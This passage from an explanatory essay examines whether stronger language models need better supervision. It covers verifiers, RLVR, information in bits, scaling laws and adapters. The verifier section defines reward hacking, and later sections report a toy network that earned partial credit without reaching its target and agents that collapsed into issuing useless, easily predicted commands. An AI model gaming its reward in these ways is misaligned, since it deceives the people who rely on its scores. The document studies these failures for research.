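# Do stronger models need better supervision? Training signals, model capacity and verifiers

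## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, supervision is the information a model receives during training about how good its output is. This information, called the supervision signal, can be a text to reproduce, a label, a score or a written comment. Some researchers argue that the signal has to improve as models grow. They think a large model learns less than it could from a crude signal, and a small model cannot use the extra information in a detailed one. The most disputed part of the argument is whether a stronger model also needs a stronger judge, which is the program, model or person that evaluates its answers. If it does, the difficulty of building judges may limit progress in AI as much as the cost of building larger models.

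### Parameters and capacity

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Our World in Data, 2026) defines these as the learnable variables, or weights, that training adjusts to improve performance. At each training step, a computer works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would improve the model's results on some examples, then shifts the parameter a little in that direction. The list of these directions is the gradient.

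The number of parameters mainly sets a model's capacity, meaning how much it can represent and store. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists reasoning models from 2025 that range from 14 billion parameters (Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning) to a trillion (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot).

In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Beren Millidge compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture. A wider aperture gathers more light and resolves finer detail, and so does a longer exposure, which stands for more training or more data. In Millidge's account, a model learns common correlations first, then rarer or more complicated ones. It stops making progress when it runs out of capacity or new data, or when the gradients become so noisy that it forgets as fast as it learns. But just as a telescope of any size needs light from something worth seeing,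 a model of any capacity needs supervision that contains something worth learning.

A model's capability is what it can do, which is different from its capacity. An untrained network with a trillion parameters has a lot of capacity but no capability, and further training can make a model far more capable without adding parameters. Discussions of supervision often use "larger" and "stronger" interchangeably, which causes some of the disagreement.

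### Three ways to train a language model

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that, at each position in a huge body of text, it gives a higher probability to the token that follows. Nobody has to grade the model's predictions, because the text contains the correct token. Millidge points out that a model cannot cheat on this objective, since the only way to do better at it is to predict the tokens better.

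Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. People or a stronger model write good answers to questions, and the model being trained learns to reproduce them token by token, using the same calculation as before. This requires a person or model able to write those answers. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that a strong enough teacher is often missing when the goal is to go beyond existing models.

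In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of being given worked ones. Each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the model that produces rollouts is called the generator (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). In Lambert's simplified account, training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats the process with the same questions.

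In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check of each rollout. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates the use of human feedback to about 2022 and says RLVR became a major stage of its own in 2025. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, writes that a model learns form from imitation, taste from preference training, and judgment from RLVR, where a program checks its output.

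*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, expresses imitation and reinforcement learning as one formula. For each token in an answer, the formula takes the parameter change that would make that token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In imitation, the coefficient is always 1 because every token of a worked answer is treated as correct. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the judge's score, and a negative coefficient makes the token less probable. The judge affects the model's learning only through this coefficient.

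Lambert recounts that in 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the bulk of it, learning from labels as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Lambert now considers reinforcement learning essential to how developers train the leading models.

### Verifiers

A verifier is anything that judges a generator's answer: a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the model's answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function on a few inputs with known results (an input of 10 should give 55). Trainers commonly give a reward of 1 only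 when every test passes, though some give partial credit. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so a trained model has to judge whether it is clear, accurate and complete.

The programs for primes and for Fibonacci numbers both give an outcome reward, a score for the final result only. A process reward scores the steps that led to it. The DeepSeek team tried both, reasoning that a single score at the end may provide too little information in complex mathematics.

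A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The Fibonacci tests, for instance, would give a false positive for a function that fails only on inputs nobody thought to test. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Alibaba group that builds the Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), argues that such errors arise because people cannot spell out everything they want from a piece of software and often notice an omission only when they see a result they dislike. Every verifier therefore measures a proxy for what its makers want. Reward hacking is when a generator earns reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task.

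### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. The DeepSeek team's solution, which has become the usual one in RLVR, is to sample a group of G answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the rest of the group. If r_i is the reward of answer number i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

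and this number becomes the coefficient for every token in the answer. Further terms in the method limit how far one update can move the model.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each rejected answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The update makes the two accepted answers more likely and the six others less likely. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the update reinforces it as strongly as the right one.

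If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when the verifier accepts k of G answers, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k)) / G, so the model learns most from an evenly split group. Some variants of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, but the model still learns nothing from a unanimous group.

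Bay and Yearick also give the chance that a group of G answers is unanimous. If the model succeeds on each try with probability p, the chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, it is under 1 percent when p is 0.5 and about 66 percent when p is 0.95. The formula is symmetrical, so the chance is also about 66 percent when p is 0.05. When nearly all of a model's answers get the same score, the signal has saturated. From solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous. A pass-or-fail signal thus depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and even a verifier that never makes a mistake can give the model nothing to learn from.

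### The premises

The argument that supervision must grow with models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A poor signal leaves much of a large model's capacity unused.
2. A rich signal is wasted on a model too weak to use it.
3. A verifier good enough for a weak model fails for a strong one.

Therefore, capacity and supervision must grow together.

*DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) states premise 1 clearly for self-driving cars. It uses models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that take in camera images and return a few waypoints for the car to follow. If an expert driver's waypoints are the only training target, the model receives very little correction for the enormous amount of input it takes in at each moment. Li and colleagues call this a "supervision deficit" and argue that it leaves much of the model's capacity to represent the scene unused. They think more footage with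 the same sparse labels would not fix the problem, so they also train the model to predict images of the road.

In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), Millidge argues more generally that the steady gains from scale come from the data, and that they appear in full only when the architecture, training procedure and objective don't limit learning. If a model can solve an objective completely, a larger model has nothing more to learn from it.

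Premise 2 is that better supervision also needs a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues replace the bare pass or fail with written feedback, such as an error message naming the line where a program divided by zero. The model rereads its own attempt alongside the message, and training shifts each token toward what the model would now consider likely. This works only if the model understands the message. A model that cannot connect the error with its cause will make bad corrections, however detailed the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues accordingly report that the method's advantage over plain scores depends on the strength of the starting model. Lambert reports something similar for reinforcement learning as a whole, in that training for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that models first needed a certain level of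 ability.

Premise 3 is the contested one. *DeepSeekMath* states a mild form of it, remarking that as training goes on, the old reward model (the trained model that scores the answers) may no longer be enough to supervise the generator. The team therefore kept retraining the reward model on the generator's latest answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in. Strength here means capability, since a generator can become too capable for its verifier within a single training run while its parameter count stays the same.

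A verifier can fail a strong generator in several ways. It can saturate, which stalls learning. It can be vulnerable to reward hacking, which is worse because the reward keeps rising while the work fails to improve or even deteriorates. Or the answers can be too hard for it to judge, so that its scores no longer track quality. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe this last problem in human judges. Longer chains of reasoning take more work to check, and on tasks at or above expert level people may need a model's help to find the mistakes. The Qwen Team warns that automatic judges can have the same problem, since a judge calibrated on weak generators may be unable to tell good answers from better ones. The team describes training as a cycle in which a verifier guides the generator until the generator outpaces it, and developers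 must then improve the verifier before it can guide the generator again.

The argument uses "better supervision" in two senses. Premises 1 and 2 concern how much information a signal conveys, while premise 3 is mostly about whether the signal is correct. A proof checker gives only one accept or reject per proof but is almost never wrong, while a written critique conveys much more and may be mistaken throughout. Evidence for premise 1 is therefore not evidence for premise 3, and a developer could need more informative signals without needing a more capable judge.

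Versions of the argument also differ in their conclusions. The Qwen Team wants the verifier to evolve along with the generator, while Yang and colleagues want rewards to develop together with what they call experience, meaning the tasks and environments a model trains on. The difference matters because harder tasks can make a saturated training signal informative again without any change to the verifier.

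### How strong is "must"?

The "must" in the conclusion can be read as three different claims. Let P be a model's performance, c its capacity and s the quality of its supervision.

The weak claim is that better supervision helps, in that raising s raises P for a given c. Hardly anyone disputes this as a general rule, but it gives no reason to think that larger models need better supervision than smaller ones.

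The middle claim is that returns shrink without better supervision. With s held fixed, each further increase in c adds less to P, and raising s would recover some of the loss. Millidge takes this position on training text, arguing that a model trained on general web pages should keep getting better at advanced mathematics as it grows, but that the gains become extremely small because those pages contain so little of it.

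The strong claim is that, with s held fixed, P reaches a ceiling that no increase in capacity can raise. The Qwen Team comes close to this claim in its June 2026 paper, concluding from its experiments with coding agents that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as the generator's capability keeps growing.

The middle and strong claims are easy to confuse because both predict that performance flattens as models grow. But diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. If every tenfold increase in parameters added the same number of points to an unbounded measure of performance, each extra parameter would add less than the one before, yet performance would keep rising without limit. An experiment with only a few model sizes can rarely distinguish such a curve from one with a ceiling. Under the middle claim, a developer eventually gains more by spending money on verifiers than on size,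 whereas under the strong claim, size eventually stops helping and better verifiers are the only way to improve.

Those who doubt the argument have several replies. A verifier that checks exactly, such as a proof checker, might work for generators of any strength as long as trainers keep finding harder problems. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a weaker verifier may be able to supervise a stronger generator. The strength a verifier needs may also depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes that for some tasks a model of the same size from another family can serve as well as a much stronger one. If a verifier's mistakes follow no pattern, they may average out over many rollouts and only slow learning. A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels may outperform that supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong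 generalization. And a model that gets better at producing answers may also get better at judging them, which would improve its supervision without a new verifier.

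## How much information a training signal carries

Bits are one way to measure the difference between the poor and rich signals in premises 1 and 2. If a model gave probability p to an outcome before it happened, the outcome carries −log₂ p bits of information. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, an event with one chance in eight carries 3, and an event the model was sure of carries none. The entropy of a signal is the average of this quantity over the signal's possible outcomes, and it limits how much information the signal can convey per use.

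### Bits per token and bits per rollout

In pretraining, the signal is the next token. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. The figure drops quickly as the model learns. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) estimates around 1 bit per token for typical training text.

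A pass-or-fail reward carries much less. If a model passes with probability p, the entropy of the outcome is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.47 at 10 percent and about 0.08 at 1 percent. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99 percent of the time also gets about 0.08 bits per rollout. These are averages. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, the rare success carries 6.6 bits and each failure only 0.015.

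A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested the accounting on a toy task in which a small neural network had to memorize one number out of N. A label naming the number carries log₂ N bits, while a verdict on a blind guess carries H(1/N). Dividing one by the other suggests that a label is worth about 7 verdicts when there are 10 options, 82 when there are 100 and 431 when there are 500. The network needed 19, 129 and 599 verdicts respectively, but only 2 labels in every case. For so crude a calculation the agreement is good. (The post itself counts each verdict as a full bit, which makes the expected gap far too small.)

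The same post also tested a reward that rose as the guess got closer to the target. This reward carries more bits than a verdict, but the network took 7,004 attempts to succeed with 10 options and had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts with 100 options. The post attributes this to reward hacking, since the network could collect partial credit for being near the target without reaching it. In a follow-up with language models, only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, which the post attributes to badly chosen settings, so the useful evidence is limited to one very simple task.

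### The argument of *LoRA Without Regret*

Schulman's article is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train a large model with fewer resources. Training leaves the original parameters frozen and adjusts only a small added set, called an adapter. Whether an adapter is big enough depends on how much information it has to absorb, so the article tries to estimate that amount for reinforcement learning.

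In the usual methods, known as policy gradients, the verifier influences an update only through the rollout's advantage. An update G can therefore carry no more information about the reward function R than the advantage does:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits per rollout. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the rollout or the size of the model. Imitation, by contrast, supplies some information at every token.

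The article applies this to Thinking Machines Lab's training run on MATH, a set of competition problems. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so at one bit per rollout the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the lab used has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter would have room for nearly twenty times the information in the run. In the experiments, training the adapter worked as well as training the full model. Schulman makes a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which would provide at most about 5.3 million bits.

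The 320,000 bits are a maximum, because a rollout yields a full bit only at a pass rate of 50 percent. If every problem had a pass rate of 5 or 95 percent, the total would be about 92,000 bits, and if the model never earned any reward, it would be zero. Schulman warns that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict its future observations might extract much more from each rollout.

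### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Ord asks how much a model can learn from a given amount of computation, measured in tokens processed. Each token takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to adjust the parameters. In pretraining, the model can learn about 3 bits per token. As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives about 3 bits per token.

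In reinforcement learning, a rollout provides at most one bit of information, at its end, so Ord uses rollout length to estimate the information per token. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. With rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, training yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. The ratio is worse for longer tasks. The evaluation organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, including both input and output. Ord guesses that a million of these might be output, and one bit per million tokens is 3 million times less than pretraining provides. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides roughly 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per token than pretraining.

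The calculation assumes a single pass-or-fail reward per rollout, a pass rate near 50 percent, and the same computing time for every token. The last assumption favours reinforcement learning because, as Beren Millidge notes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), writing a rollout token by token takes much more computing time than reading existing text. Partial credit could raise the number of bits per rollout, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. The biggest caveat, which Ord raises himself, is that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

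Reinforcement learning works much better than one would expect from such ratios. Millidge, who at first accepted reasoning like Ord's, observes that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be almost unthinkable in pretraining. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits makes the gains narrow, so models improve greatly on the tasks they practise and little elsewhere. Millidge thinks that counting bits leaves out what the bits are about.

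### Signals between the two extremes

A process reward can provide more than one bit per rollout. If a verifier marks each of 20 steps as right or wrong, the marks carry at most 20 bits, and fewer when most of the steps are obviously fine. They also narrow down where an answer went wrong, which a single mark for the whole answer cannot do.

On-policy distillation goes further and scores every token. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer, and a stronger teacher model then computes how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens in the same place. The score for a token is

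log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.9 (in natural logarithms), and training makes the token less likely. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, by Kevin Lu (2025), the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning but barely penalize the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from that reasoning.

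Here is roughly how the signals compare for an answer of 10,000 tokens:

| Signal | Information per answer |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 1 or 99 percent | 0.08 bits |
| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 50 percent | 1 bit |
| A right-or-wrong mark for each of 20 steps | at most 20 bits |
| A teacher's score for every token | grows with the number of tokens |
| A worked answer to imitate | about 10,000 bits, at 1 bit per token |

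Thinking Machines Lab measured how much faster a model learns from the denser signal. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Because distillation also works with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, the lab estimates that it takes 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab also cites results from the Qwen team, whose small model scored 67.6 percent on a competition test after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4 percent after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

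The first experiment is the fairer comparison, since student and teacher have the same design and starting point. Still, reinforcement learning had to search for a better way of solving the problems, while distillation only had to copy it, which Lu describes as a shortcut to what the search found. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) draws a practical rule from this difference: sparse rewards suit models that can explore and find better behaviour, and dense scores from a teacher suit compressing that behaviour into another model.

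A signal that scores every token may still carry little information at most of them. *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues) reports that most tokens get a score close to zero. A few strongly negative scores can dominate the updates, and they sometimes suppress plausible lines of reasoning.

### Bits that teach nothing

Text made of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits per token, the most any text with that vocabulary can carry. This figure stays the same however long a model trains on the text, because there is no pattern to learn. Measured only in bits, random text would be the richest possible training text.

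Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the part of the information that a model can learn from the part that is noise. They consider every program that could predict the data within a fixed amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimizes

(length of the program) + (bits still needed to specify the data, given its predictions)

Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity. It measures the structure a learner can extract, while the second term measures what remains unpredictable. For random text, the best program is very short, so epiplexity is almost zero and nearly all the bits fall into the second term. When they estimated both terms for web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most information but the least structure, and over 99 percent of their information was random. Web text had the most structure, but structure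 was still a tiny fraction of its total information.

The split depends on the learner. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a 2020 paper that introduced a related measure, gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. In the classical sense they contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the resulting board or with the board before the moves. Both versions contain the same total information, but models that saw the board first had to work out which moves led to it, and they learned more structure. They later did about as well as the other models on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was winning.

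Useless bits can also harm a model. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its own unfiltered answers. The answers contained nothing new for the model to learn, but each batch differed slightly from its average behaviour by chance. Training on these random differences made the model worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

### Bits about the task

Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Most of the bits in a worked solution concern wording, layout and the order of the steps. A 500-token solution might carry 500 bits, but only a few determine whether the answer is right.

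In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) offer a hypothesis for why reinforcement learning can work with far fewer trained parameters than imitation. If a model samples k answers to a problem, they carry at most k × H(p) bits of useful information, and the rest is noise. The reward helps separate the two because the features that make an answer succeed tend to occur together with it, while incidental features occur with and without it. Over many samples, the useful features add up and the incidental ones cancel out. A demonstration provides no such comparison, so the model has to learn the incidental features along with the essential ones.

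Millidge makes the same point about pretraining, where most tokens have little to do with any one task and their gradients act as noise for it. A developer can train a model to imitate its own successful answers, which gives a target at every token, or use reinforcement learning, which gives one reward per answer. Millidge reports, without giving figures, that imitation does worse in practice. This is the best evidence that the number of bits is not decisive, because if it were, imitation would do much better.

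This explains how one bit about a rare success can be worth more than thousands about style. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a group of eight attempts. The group-relative formula gives the successful answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the update is concentrated on the success. Millidge's argument assumes that the reward captures exactly what the trainers want. It also applies only where the model is already close to succeeding, because a few bits could never teach it something like a language from scratch.

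### Information that training ignores

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by typing commands into a computer terminal and reading the output, which includes error messages, file listings and test results. In standard training, the agent uses this output as context for its next action but learns nothing directly from it. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, trains a model to solve problems by running code, and excludes the code's output from the parameter updates. RLVR reduces everything an environment returns to one number, and Hübotter and colleagues regard this reduction as its real bottleneck.

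*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added a second objective to reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict what the terminal will print after each of its commands. This needs no extra rollouts and no teacher. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the success rate rose from 2.70 to 5.17 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 5.17 to 10.79 percent for one with 14 billion. With five attempts per task, successes rose from 12 to 23 and from 23 to 48, so the doubling is based on small numbers. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, gained just one success. Reinforcement learning alone barely improved the models' predictions of terminal output, which suggests that the reward was not conveying this information.

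More of this signal was not always better. The models memorized the standard warnings about badly formatted commands within about 60 steps, and those tokens then added little training signal. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the prediction objective four times its usual weight, the models in some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tried the same idea at the imitation stage. Terminal output made up about 45 percent of their 50,000 recorded agent sessions, and they compared models that learned to predict both this output and the agent's actions with models that learned only the actions. The two groups scored about the same before reinforcement learning but differed after it. At 4 billion parameters, the models trained on both solved 7.2 percent of Terminal-Bench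 tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6 percent for those trained only on actions. At 8 billion, they did slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0 against 12.3 percent) but better when allowed sixteen (27.0 against 23.6 percent). Models that learned the terminal output first and the actions afterwards showed no such benefit, though they were trained on the same amount of both, so the value of the extra information depended on when the model received it.

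### What "richer" should mean

One training signal is richer than another if it gives the model more usable information about how to do the task well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that a given class of models can exploit. This is a better measure than a raw count of bits, which ranks random text above a textbook and a misleading partial-credit reward above a correct pass-or-fail verdict.

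The information in a training signal can be measured per example or per unit of computation. Distillation provides a great deal per example: Thinking Machines Lab roughly matched the teacher's performance by training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. How much it provides per unit of computation depends on whether a teacher is already available. Predicting terminal output adds little information about the task per token, but it takes almost no extra computation because the rollouts already exist. A developer who is short of verified problems should care most about information per example, and one who is short of computing power should care most about information per unit of computation.

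This definition makes richness depend on what a particular model can use, so a detailed critique that a weak model cannot follow is not a rich signal for that model, and premise 2 becomes true by definition. To test the premise, researchers have to describe the signal independently of the model, give the same signal to weaker and stronger models, and see which of them benefit.

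## Whether poor signals leave a large model's parameters unused

Premise 1 is easiest to examine in pretraining, where researchers have scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The usual formula is

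L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data.

### The floor set by the data

Suppose that L₀ = 1.5, A = 500, B = 2,000 and a = b = 1/3. These constants are invented for the example.

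| Parameters | Loss on 1 trillion tokens | Loss on 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| 10 billion | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| 100 billion | 1.81 | 1.70 |
| 1 trillion | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| No limit | 1.70 | 1.59 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss less than half as much as the previous one. With 1 trillion tokens of training text, the loss cannot fall below 1.70, however large the model. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches that loss when it trains on ten times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study concluded that developers with more computing power should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion. Many large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

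The formula therefore contains a ceiling like the one in the strong claim, but only for the quantity of data. D counts tokens regardless of their quality, so the formula cannot predict how much a model would gain from better text. In the example, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.11 at every model size, so the formula also doesn't imply that large models gain more from extra data. But the share of the removable loss due to a shortage of data rises with model size, from 29 percent for the smallest model to 80 percent for the model with a trillion parameters.

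### What larger models learn from the same data

With N fixed, the formula also has a limit, set by the model's size, below which more data cannot push the loss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Why Larger Models Learn More* to separate small models that have trained too little from those that can never catch up. With the constants above, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 18.5 trillion tokens to match a model ten times larger that had trained on 1 trillion. A 1-billion-parameter model could never match the 10-billion-parameter model in the table, because its loss cannot go below 2.00 and the larger model's loss is already 1.93.

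To find out what the smaller model misses, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks of various widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task. A network needs room for at least five to learn anything about the rare task, although the smaller network could have learned that task if trained on it alone.

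A network also has to retain what it learns between one rare example and the next. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples at once to keep the total the same. Small networks learned something from each batch, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote the same parameters. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates, and the networks retained what they learned about the rare task and built on it.

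The same pattern appeared in language models. The team pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two artificial tasks, at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at the lower rates, and they also solved examples they had not trained on.

This complicates premise 1. The extra parameters were most useful when a task had only one example in ten batches, which is a very poor signal. More frequent examples would have helped the small models most, so a better signal can replace capacity as well as complement it. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and they regard interference between tasks as only part of the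 reason scale helps.

Larger models can keep learning rarer things only if the supervision contains them. Two of Millidge's conditions for successful scaling concern this. The first is that the objective must have no easy optimum. Next-token prediction qualifies because every further regularity a model discovers lowers its loss, whereas a model that sorts pictures into a few classes can succeed while ignoring most of what they show. The second is that the data must contain ever finer structure that a model can learn, which rules out both very simple data and noise.

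RLVR on a fixed set of problems does not meet the first condition, because the signal saturates once a model reliably solves them all. Premise 1 should therefore be more plausible for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

### How few parameters reinforcement learning needs

If outcome rewards carry as little information as the bit counts suggest, a small adapter should be able to absorb all of it. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix W:

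W′ = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, so rank 1 gives the smallest adapter of this kind. After finding that rank 1 matched full training on MATH, Thinking Machines Lab repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. Training went almost identically at every rank, and the models with small adapters also learned to check their work and abandon failed approaches. Low-rank adapters did fall behind in imitation training on large datasets, after a number of steps that depended on their rank. The method can therefore detect a shortage of capacity, but none appeared in reinforcement learning.

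In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters' capacity by training them to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and since it has no pattern, a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. On a small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full training. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5. These results support Thinking Machines Lab's assumption of 2 bits per parameter. Once the scale of the output could adjust, an adapter on a randomly initialized network stored slightly more than one on a pretrained network, so the capacity does not come from pretraining.

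Tan and colleagues then trained adapters with 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 77 percent to about 94 percent with either method. The adapters trained by imitation stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and those trained by reinforcement learning stored about 57. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general, but both are a tiny fraction of the millions of bits such an adapter can hold.

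Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the main directions in which each existing weight matrix acts and forms fixed random combinations of them. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination. Many layers share the same adjustments, so the number of trained parameters can fall to one. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Imitation with 13 parameters reached 83 percent, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

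The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent, but its results table lists 88.2 percent for this model and 76.0 percent for one with 3 billion parameters. By the table's figures, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points, a smaller gain than the text implies. The results on harder problems are better evidence. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.3 percent without training, 50.1 with 13 parameters trained and 55.2 with all of them trained, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full training. Another Qwen model, specialized in mathematics, gained more from full training (22 points), but training 196 parameters gave it only 29 percent of that gain.

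Morris and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of the performance of full training, and that the smallest updates improved only the larger models. Training left the other billions of parameters unchanged, but the model still uses them for every token it writes, and the 13 adjustments work only because of what those parameters already do.

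If the information in the reward determined how many parameters training needs, denser rewards should need larger adapters. Gernitis tested this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course. The project compared an outcome reward, a process reward and a teacher's score for every token. It tested each with adapters of five ranks and with full training, and ran each combination three times. The model solved 37.5 percent of the test problems before training.

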